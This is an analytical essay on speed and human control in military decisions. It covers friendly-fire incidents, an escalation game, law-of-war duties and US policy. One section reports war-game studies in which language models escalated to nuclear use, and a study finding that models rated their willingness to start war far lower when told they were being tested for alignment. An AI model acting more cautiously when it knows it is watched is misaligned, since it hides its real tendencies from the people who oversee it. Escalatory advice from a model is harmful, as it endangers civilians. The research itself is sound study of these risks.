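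Software could have caught that mistake by comparing the spoken report "descending" with the recorded altitude. Automatic fire might still have hit the airliner. The computer would have used the right altitude, but the result would also have depended on criteria people had set beforehand. In 2003, Patriot's criteria were broad enough to include a friendly Tornado jet returning from a mission.

### The Gettysburg, 2024

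In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and this time both the equipment and the people failed. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had fired drones and anti-ship missiles at the Gettysburg's group. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier attacks of this kind had left sailors just seconds to decide. The cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed, so they mistook two jets approaching the carrier Harry S. Truman for missiles and fired at both. The two men in the first jet ejected and survived, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

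TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation. The cruiser's IFF system was not working, and the people on watch didn't know. The data link that shares aircraft positions had failed repeatedly. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had no part in planning that day's mission. The Navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The investigators still held the captain responsible, because the information available to him, taken as a whole, did not justify firing.

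The officer on watch took almost five minutes to order a hold on fire after the first report that something was wrong, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Supervised automatic fire depends on someone stopping a mistaken shot in time. If an interceptor flies for 15 seconds, an order that takes five minutes comes too late to stop it, and here the order also came too late to stop the second shot.

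### The Gulf in 2026

The clearest case of friendly fire in the war with Iran was over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. Ryan, in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*, cites a Central Command statement that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, says experts who studied images concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the F-15Es. If so, a crewed fighter fired the shot, and the case is poor evidence about automatic batteries. Public information does not fully explain the misidentification.

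A day earlier, the defences at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait had made the opposite error and missed an attacking drone. American soldiers had sheltered in bunkers since 7 a.m. and heard the all-clear at about 9:38. Some 20 minutes later, an Iranian drone hit their command post and killed six of them. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports an Army review's finding that radar never detected the drone and no alarm sounded before it struck. The defenders therefore had no time to decide, and automatic fire could not have helped.

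Pentagon leaders had reportedly rejected repeated advice to send Ukrainian interceptor drones to bases in the region, according to News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026). Those interceptors have a record of success against this family of drones, but they too would have needed something to detect the incoming drone.

American policy has since moved towards faster defence against drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth, in a memo dated 5 November 2026, told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction." The memo mainly concerns slow approvals for buying and fielding such weapons, not the seconds before a shot. A log of delays will help show the harm caused by caution, but commanders would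 also need a record of mistaken shots and near misses to see the harm caused by haste. Hawley describes reports of Patriot close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, which the Army did not act on in the 12 years before its crews shot down the Tornado and the F/A-18.

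## How faster decisions on both sides can escalate a crisis

Two rival armed forces can each speed up their decisions for fear that the other will act first. Both then lose time to recognise a false alarm or an accident. When a Patriot battery shoots down a friendly aircraft, its own side can stop and investigate. In a crisis between two states, the opponent also reacts to a mistake, perhaps before anyone has identified it as one.

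### How a false alarm produces real evidence

Suppose country A's radar shows a missile that doesn't exist, and A's staff need six minutes to find the fault. If A and its rival both wait for such checks, neither acts during those six minutes.

Suppose both sides have automated their early responses. After one minute, A's software orders its missile launchers out of their shelters. B's satellites detect the movement, and at minute two B's software sends up its aircraft. A's radar picks them up at minute three. A's staff find the fault at minute six and can delete the false missile from their screens, but by then B's real aircraft are in the air.

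To A's staff, the aircraft look like independent confirmation of an attack, but B launched them only because A's launchers had moved. This error is like counting one report twice, but it is harder to catch because the new report is true. Both countries are now closer to war, even though neither has let a machine fire a weapon.

In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) argues that fast AI can limit an adversary's responses and "compress opportunities for political intervention." She presents this as a source of power, but the political leaders of the country using the AI can lose those opportunities too. She proposes moving authority between people and machines as the tempo and the risk of escalation change, with a person approving the decisions that commit a country. That is difficult in a crisis because tempo and risk tend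 to rise together, so the need for machine speed grows just as careful human judgment becomes more important.

### The delegation game

A simple game shows why two governments might both give up a delay that protects them. Each government can either keep a human check before its forces respond or delegate the response to machines. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

If only one side delegates, it gains 3 from being faster and the slower side loses 3. Each side that delegates also adds a risk of accidental war, and that risk lowers each country's payoff by 2.

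| | B keeps the delay | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the delay | A 0, B 0 | A −5, B +1 |
| A delegates | A +1, B −5 | A −4, B −4 |

A does better by delegating whether B keeps the delay (+1 instead of 0) or delegates too (−4 instead of −5). B faces the same choice, so both delegate and end up with −4, although both would have had 0 if they had kept the delay. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory of choices that are sensible for each side but have a bad joint result.

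Being faster is worth *g* to a government, and each side that delegates decisions to machines imposes accident harm *c* on both sides. Delegating is the better choice for a government whenever *g* is greater than *c*, because it weighs its own gain only against its own share of the risk, ignoring the harm to the other. If *c* is greater than *g*, both governments keep the delay without any agreement. A country whose submarines can still retaliate after a surprise attack loses less by being slow, so its *g* is smaller and it can wait more safely.

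The game is easier to escape if being the only fast side gains 1 instead of 3, while being the slower side still costs 3. Delegating alone is then worth −1, so a government delegates only if it expects its rival to. Reassurance can work in this version, whereas in the original A would delegate even if it knew that B had kept its delay.

A government's beliefs about its rivals can help escalate a crisis even when those beliefs are wrong. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief asserts that America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than the United States is. Its figures are about cyberattacks. The average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack fell from a year around 2021 to a day in 2026. These figures don't show how quickly any foreign army fires, but an officer who believes the article's claim still has a reason to delegate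 decisions to machines.

Each side also has difficulty reassuring the other that its systems won't escalate a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no one can yet verify whether an advanced model would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Inspectors can count missiles, but a crew can switch a system like Patriot from semi-automatic to automatic after the inspectors leave.

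Real governments have more choices than the game allows. They deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish or reward each other later, and they can automate the defence of a ship without automating an attack on a city.

### The 2010 flash crash and its five-second pause

People who worry about fast military systems often compare them with the automated traders behind the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index of American shares fell about 1,000 points that day, mostly within minutes, and then quickly recovered most of the loss.

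A joint report by the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced much of the fall to a large investor's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when trading volume rose, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and rapidly traded them among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster still. Critics dispute how much the program mattered, but the feedback resembles the imaginary radar alarm because the software treated a reaction to its own selling as new information.

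An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for some minutes, and a few sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices.

The pause worked because every order for those contracts passed through one exchange, which could stop all traders at once, so nobody could gain by continuing to trade there. Two hostile states have no shared authority that can pause them both. If A pauses alone, it becomes the slower side in the delegation game, and missiles already in flight keep going. Nor can anyone undo a strike afterwards, as the exchanges did when they cancelled trades.

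The crash is therefore good evidence that automated systems can interact in ways none of their owners wanted. We can infer little from it about how often this would happen between armed forces, which interact far less often than traders and have different aims. The closest military substitutes for a trading halt are hotlines and ceasefires, which both sides have to choose to use while they are afraid of each other.

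### Early war games with language models

A government that wants to decide faster might also ask a language model what to do. Researchers have tested what models choose in simulated crises. The first tests used models that are now several generations old.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in 150 games. In each game, one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: calm, an invasion and a cyberattack.

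All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases one of the countries used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model lacked the usual training to follow human preferences, so it was a poor guide to how commercial products would behave. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar results in 12 newer models.

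No people played Rivera's game, so it can't show whether the models were more warlike than human leaders. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a fictional crisis near Taiwan, first on how to use a new AI-enabled weapon and then on what to do after it had killed Chinese militia members by mistake. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams playing the same game, 80 times for each configuration.

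GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. The models were not always more aggressive than the experts. They were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the new weapon do the targeting.

The simulated teams were also poor stand-ins for people because they barely argued, and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. A president who asked such a system for a range of opinions would have got the same opinion several times.

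### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three newer models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Each model appeared 14 times, counting its game against itself twice.

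| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers three cases. Gemini's was deliberate, but in GPT-5.2's two cases the model chose a lower level and the game's accident rule raised it. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming a more severe one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental. At 10 percent, ten such actions would carry about a 65 percent chance of at least one accident.

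Threats seldom calmed the other side. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons. It used them in 17 percent of its appearances in open-ended games and in every appearance in games with a fixed last turn. Payne warns that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of other details in those scenarios. The deadlines also set when the game ended, not how long a model had to think. The result therefore suggests that a player who is about to lose for good will gamble, but it doesn't show that hurried reasoning makes models more aggressive.

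The rules encouraged escalation as well. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and gaining enough territory won the game outright. A real leader who used a nuclear weapon would also have to consider the deaths, the effect on allies and the consequences over the following decade. Payne had no human players, so it's unclear how many people would have done the same under these rules.

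### How the set-up changes the answer

Later studies found very different rates of nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 situations written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country the model was advising and asked each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, but recommended using them in fewer than 2 percent.

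In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) told nine models that they were advising the only nuclear power in a board game, that their leaders expected to win, and that the enemy could not retaliate. Five of the models launched in nearly every condition, even when they were already winning.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It launched in 93 to 100 percent of Touchent's runs, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of Payne's open-ended games, and chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen's escalation questions. No single figure can describe how often the model recommends a nuclear strike, because that depends on what the question rewards and whether an opponent can hit back.

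Even the language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches. When Touchent instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese about an English prompt, it launched in 37 percent of runs, compared with 93 percent when he told it to reason in English. He ran each condition only 30 times, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

Models also answer differently when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Across 12,800 answers, adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average rating from about 21 to 7, and ratings fell for every model. A model could therefore look more cautious in a safety test it has been told about than it would be in a military headquarters.

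Some researchers see this sensitivity as good news. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. Telling the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 percent, and making its choices less random cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

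The finding also warrants more caution than Elbaum and Panter suggest, because a few words can also make a model escalate more. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulation of a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, though an appeal to norms had the opposite effect. An angry official who asks for "strong options" could unintentionally prime the model in the same way. Elbaum and Panter also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their aims, which a government would want to know before adopting their prompts.

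In all these games the model makes the choice, but a real staff would more likely ask it to summarise reports or draft several options, and people would then argue about them. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options, the models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation, often proposing a combination such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The experiments are better at showing that a model's advice is unstable than at predicting what a leader would hear or do.

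### When faster analysis gives leaders more time

Speed can also work against escalation. If software confirms or dismisses a warning sooner, leaders have longer to decide, and they can keep the decision for themselves.

Suppose a government has 20 minutes between a warning and the last moment it could respond. If analysts need 12 minutes to compare the warning with other evidence, leaders have 8 minutes left. If software does the comparison in 2 minutes, leaders have 18. In the delegation game, faster analysis reduces the disadvantage of keeping the decision with a human, because the side that does so is no longer so much slower than a side that delegates it.

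Faster analysis gives leaders more time only if the evidence already exists. Software can check at once whether a rival announced a test launch for that morning, or whether a sensor has just reported a fault. But if the answer depends on a radar that cannot detect the missiles until minute 11, leaders have only 9 minutes left even if the analysis is instant. Stanislav Petrov faced this limit with the Soviet ground radars in 1983.

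Faster analysis gives leaders more time to decide only if the deadline stays the same. If planners respond by moving it from minute 20 to minute 10, leaders again have 8 minutes. An opponent can also shorten the time, for instance by placing missiles closer.

A wrong answer does more harm the sooner people believe it. If the software wrongly confirms an attack at minute 2, the remaining 18 minutes help only if someone uses them to look for an innocent explanation. Wrongly dismissing a real attack is also dangerous, but less so for a country that can retaliate later. Such a country has good reason to use fast software mainly to look for signs of a false alarm, and to treat a confirmation as a reason to keep checking.

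### What states have agreed about nuclear weapons

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over such decisions, the first time their two countries had said so jointly.

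The statement is a political commitment, not a treaty, and it includes no way to check that either country keeps it. It may last anyway, because delegating a nuclear launch offers little to a country whose forces can survive a first strike, which makes *g* small in the game, while *c* is enormous.

The pledge covers the decision to use a weapon, but not the warnings and options that leaders rely on to make it. Jensen and colleagues found that when they asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, some runs recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use and others did not. A president with full control of the decision could therefore receive a nuclear option only because a staff officer had run the query once more. The pledge also does not cover conventional forces, so the launchers and aircraft in the radar example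 could move automatically without breaking it.

In September 2026, after President Donald Trump's summit with Xi, Axios reported that the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a new dialogue with China about advanced AI. Such a channel could help with accidents like those in Payne's game, in which only one side knew an escalation was unintended. But a message takes time to send, and the other side has to decide whether to believe it. In the radar example, B's aircraft take off one minute after A's launchers move, and A's staff don't discover their mistake until four minutes after that.

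## Arguments and rules for keeping a human decision

The law of war requires people to verify their targets, but no treaty in force requires a person to approve each attack. So supporters of a human decision also appeal to accountability, the morality of killing, and a person's ability to notice what the data leave out. These arguments hold only if the person reviewing a strike can examine the evidence and refuse to approve it, and the current rules do little to guarantee that.

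### Verification, doubt and proportionality

The most detailed duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, explains how they apply. Armed forces may attack only military objectives, things that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time." A former barracks therefore has to qualify as a military objective on the day of the attack, regardless of its use when it was entered in a database.

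Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, and refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. What is feasible depends on their time and resources. A crew with 15 seconds to decide about a missile may only be able to look once at the track data. For a fixed building that satellites can photograph freely, feasible precautions include at least reasonably current data, according to Just Security.

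If the duty depends on what is feasible, software that saves time should make the duty stricter. A staff that can assemble a target list in minutes instead of hours has less excuse for not opening the file on each building. A commander could reply that the time saved is needed for other targets. The law has no formula for dividing that time, but the reply is weak when nothing forces the headquarters to strike that building today.

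The Protocol also says that if the staff are unsure whether a school, a house or another normally civilian object is serving a military purpose, they must presume that it isn't. It doesn't define doubt as a percentage. In the earlier example of a detector searching 100,000 objects, only 8 percent of the alerts were launchers, so an officer who fired on an alert alone would usually hit something else, and hardly any lawyer would defend that. When a second independent sensor had confirmed the alert, the chance that the object was a launcher rose to 89 percent. Lawyers could disagree about firing at that level, and much would depend on whether another look was possible. An officer who sees only the label "launcher", without the score, doesn't know there is any doubt to resolve.

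Proportionality means comparing the civilian harm and the military advantage that planners expect from a strike. Software can help estimate the harm, but the two have no common unit. Suppose a model predicts that a strike on a launcher will kill four civilians. A commander might judge that acceptable if the launcher is about to fire at a city, and excessive if it has broken down. A limit of four deaths fixed in advance would treat both cases alike. The comparison also fails if the verification of the target was wrong. Just Security points out that planners who took the Minab school for an unoccupied military building could have expected almost no civilian deaths.

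These duties fall on people, and some require judgement. But a person can also plan an attack by deciding where, when and at what a Patriot battery may fire automatically, and the Protocol does not require separate approval for each shot. The legal argument for keeping a human decision is therefore strongest for a building that planners chose days ago and weakest for a fast missile.

### How far these duties bind the United States

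The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. It is still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they accept them as law. Just Security describes the definition of a military objective and the precautions in Article 57 as customary law.

The rule on doubt has been less settled in US policy. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to say that customary law did not include this presumption. A July 2023 revision reversed that position, and the manual now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The manual is department guidance, so a later defense secretary can change it again.

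American lawyers also apply a good-faith test. If a commander reasonably and honestly believed that a target was lawful, the attack satisfies the duty even if the belief was wrong. Most disputes are about what was reasonable. Relying on software could be reasonable if the staff know what it checks and how often it fails. The staff at Central Command who expected Maven to flag stale intelligence would have trouble meeting that standard.

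### Who can be held to account

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmer didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't predict the weapon's choice, and punishing a machine is pointless. Requiring a human to decide on each strike seems to solve this by making that person responsible.

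People approved the targets in Iran, however, and it is still unclear who will be held responsible for Minab. Just Security examines three ways to prosecute an individual, two of them under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The United States hasn't joined that treaty either.

| Charge | What a prosecutor must prove | Difficulty at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| War crime under the Rome Statute | Intent to attack a civilian object | Staff seem to have believed the old record |
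| Command responsibility under the Rome Statute | The commander knew, or consciously disregarded clear information | Someone must show that a warning reached the commander |
| Dereliction of duty under US military law | A person knew of a duty and failed, wilfully or negligently, to perform it | The failure must belong to one identifiable person in uniform |

Just Security considers dereliction the most realistic charge because it doesn't require intent. Its analysis dates from when only a preliminary inquiry existed. CNN's sources later claimed that officials had ignored warnings about old data. If they did, command responsibility is more plausible than it seemed then.

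The charge of dereliction doesn't apply to civilians, such as the engineers who build targeting software. It also doesn't help if ten people each did a small part of the checking and nobody had the job of confirming what the building was. An approval on a screen identifies the last person in the process, who may have had the least opportunity to find the mistake. To hold the right person to account, investigators need to know what each person had to check, what they saw, and how long they had. Accountability is therefore at least as good a reason to keep such records as to require an approval.

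A state can owe compensation for an unlawful attack by its forces even if no court convicts anyone, and that would also be true if a machine had chosen the target. Sparrow's responsibility gap concerns only the punishment of individuals, which matters for deterrence and for the victims' families.

### Moral responsibility for killing

Some critics would object even to a machine that never broke the law. They think whoever takes a life should have reasons for it and have to live with the decision. A machine that fires because a score has passed a threshold has no reasons of its own and will not regret a mistake.

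The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, partly shares this view. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants a treaty that bans both unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and limits the rest. The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters. The ban on targeting people would apply even to an accurate machine, so it needs a moral justification as well.

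Long-range weapons complicate this argument. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference never considers the individuals who will die there, and few people think this alone makes artillery immoral. A defender of the argument can reply that somebody chose to attack that place, on that day, for a purpose. But then the argument requires only that a person judge the attack as a whole, and a commander who sets the rules for an automatic system in advance could claim to have done that.

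Requiring a human decision is harder to defend if the person makes the results worse. Suppose a machine working alone would choose 5 wrong targets in every 100, and a machine with a human reviewer would choose 7. Over 1,000 targets, the reviewer would add 20 wrongful strikes. This is possible, since in several experiments people with a decision aid did worse than the aid alone. In that case, someone who values the human decision for its own sake has to say how many extra deaths it is worth, while someone who cares only about the number of deaths should give it up. Neither side can currently tell whether a reviewer increases or reduces errors in real targeting, because armed forces don't publish error rates with or without one.

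### What a reviewer can notice

One argument for keeping a human decision is that people notice what the data leave out. Measurement could settle whether they do, but the Minab and Kabul cases can't, because they point in opposite directions. In Minab, one analyst noticed the changes to the school, while in Kabul, the team watching the car misread what it saw.

Evidence that the machine doesn't have helps a reviewer catch its mistakes. In the earlier example, the machine made 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the reviewer could spot 40 of them, assuming that her mistakes and the machine's were independent. If 30 of the 50 come from wrong entries in a database that she also relies on, she can spot only some of the other 20. At the same rate of 80 percent, she would spot 16 instead of 40.

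This argument justifies a human reviewer only while people have evidence that the software lacks, or use the same evidence better. If a program could compare every target with new images and local maps more reliably than a tired officer, the reviewer would add less, but the arguments from accountability and morality wouldn't change.

### The opponent who does not wait

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued for speed in a speech at SpaceX in January 2026. He said military AI would be a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment," meaning systems that don't quite do what their users intend. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* also quotes him complaining about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years."

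Those cycles concern how the Pentagon develops and buys technology. It could buy software in weeks without reducing the time an officer has to check a target. Under the counter-drone memo of November 2026, for example, lawyers should generally review new weapons within 10 days, but the rules for using those weapons stay the same, according to the official release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

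Waiting for a human decision can lose a fight, as it can for a crew under missile attack. Radio jamming creates a similar problem even when time isn't short. Drones cause an estimated 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. If a drone needs a pilot's approval in its last seconds and jamming cuts the link, it misses. A drone that can finish the attack alone still hits, and a person may already have made the decision by picking out the target before the link failed.

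An army that skips its checks also wastes ammunition. If it fired at every alert from the detector in the 100,000-object example, it would use about 12 missiles for each launcher it hit. An opponent who knew this could raise that number with decoys. The argument from competition therefore holds mainly for targets that are shooting or about to disappear.

### Fear, fatigue and anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that machines might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until an enemy shoots, and it doesn't want revenge. A 2006 US Army mental-health survey of troops in Iraq gives his argument some support. About one in ten soldiers and marines reported hitting civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were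 nearly twice as likely to have done so.

Arkin's point is strongest for soldiers at close range. Headquarters staff are rarely in immediate danger. They do get tired, but rest and shorter shifts are obvious remedies. They can also be frightened or angry, as the strike cell in Kabul may have been three days after the airport bombing.

Automating the last step doesn't remove the influence of such feelings, because people still choose the settings. After an attack, an angry commander could lower a detector's threshold, which in the earlier table raised the number of false alerts fivefold. That change would affect everyone in the region the software searches, not just the people near one angry soldier. Unlike a soldier's temper, though, the setting leaves a record, and a colleague can question and reverse it. Comparing people with machines would require both error rates under the same conditions,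 including errors caused by how people set up the machine.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, described another danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. Her main cases are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

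Not every operator who takes the blame is a crumple zone. In the Navy's view, the captain of the Gettysburg could have avoided his mistake despite the faulty equipment. Elish's description better fits a lone reviewer of 5,000 targets a day, who would have 17 seconds for each. If the reviewer approves a school as a target, the log will record that approval but may not record who decided that one reviewer was enough.

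The armed forces would not make the machine's errors any rarer by removing such a reviewer and calling the system autonomous, even if the reviewer takes time, catches little and shields everyone else. Removing the step would only stop people from mistaking the approval for protection. The view that this check is weak has wide support. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing in Congress on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

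The better response is to redesign the review so that it can change the outcome. Swaroop and colleagues found that hurried people followed poor advice less often when they had to give their own answer before seeing it, so a targeting officer could describe a building from a new image before seeing its label. She would also need the authority to hold a target back without proving that it is civilian, and the officer who sets the number of targets per reviewer should be accountable for that number. Nobody has tested these changes together on real targeting staffs, so an effect on error rates is only a reasonable expectation.

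### What Directive 3000.09 leaves open

The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and it makes senior officials responsible for reviewing and testing the weapons. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023 but left the core unchanged, as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports.

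The phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). American officials have defended the vagueness as deliberate, because the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons and situations. It does differ, but the vagueness also prevents outsiders from showing that a level was inappropriate. The Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

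Decision-support software mostly falls outside the directive. Maven waits for a person to act, whereas autonomous weapons, under the 2012 definition quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, act "without further intervention by a human operator." The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. A missile can meet that requirement even if the operator chose the target from a list that software ranked and a reviewer approved in seconds. The directive does not expressly require any level of human judgment in making the list. It does name failures in the interaction between people and machines as a cause of unintended attacks, which fairly describes the main risk with Maven, but it applies this only to weapons.

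President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Both could happen after a strike, so this is a weaker requirement than approval beforehand. The part on accountability keeps commanders responsible, but the duties it lists concern free speech, ideological bias and surveillance, and don't include checking targets. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions should be updated rather than replaced.

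The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make the phrase more specific. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished in June, would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene in its actions and return it to manual control. The armed forces would have to record the data and logic behind each selection of a target, which would help to establish who saw what, and a new repository would collect failures and near misses. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and it relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. The Arms Control Association describes the draft as covering military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so parts of it could apply to software like Maven. Congress still hadn't finished the bill on 17 November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*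 (2026).

### How the Pentagon follows its own guidance

In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon promised an "'AI-first' warfighting force across all components." On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build autonomous and robotic systems and supply them to the rest of the armed forces. The last new command was Space Command in 2019, according to The Straits Times. The Senate committee had also proposed a command for autonomous systems, so this part of the policy has support beyond Hegseth's office.

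The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 that the Pentagon's Responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February and was unlikely to fill more. The division helps teach staff about six non-binding principles from a 2021 memo, including verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR, in a report that KJZZ carried, that the principles are something "the department has signaled that should be implemented."

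GAO surveyed one official from each of 10 projects, out of more than 300 that use AI. Some identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. Six officials said their teams had identified risks of using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

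Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three in ten would be compatible with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent. Some were at an early stage, when monitoring plans may not exist yet, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. An official who reports a risk may be more careful than one who reports none. The lack of monitoring is still the most worrying answer, because detectors can lose accuracy in the field without anyone noticing. The Pentagon accepted GAO's advice to clarify responsibilities and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

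### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-known American dispute about human control began over a contract. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, but prohibited its use for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans." In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use. Anthropic refused the day before his 27 February deadline. On 3 March, he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a product from its systems. These dates come from an appeals court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

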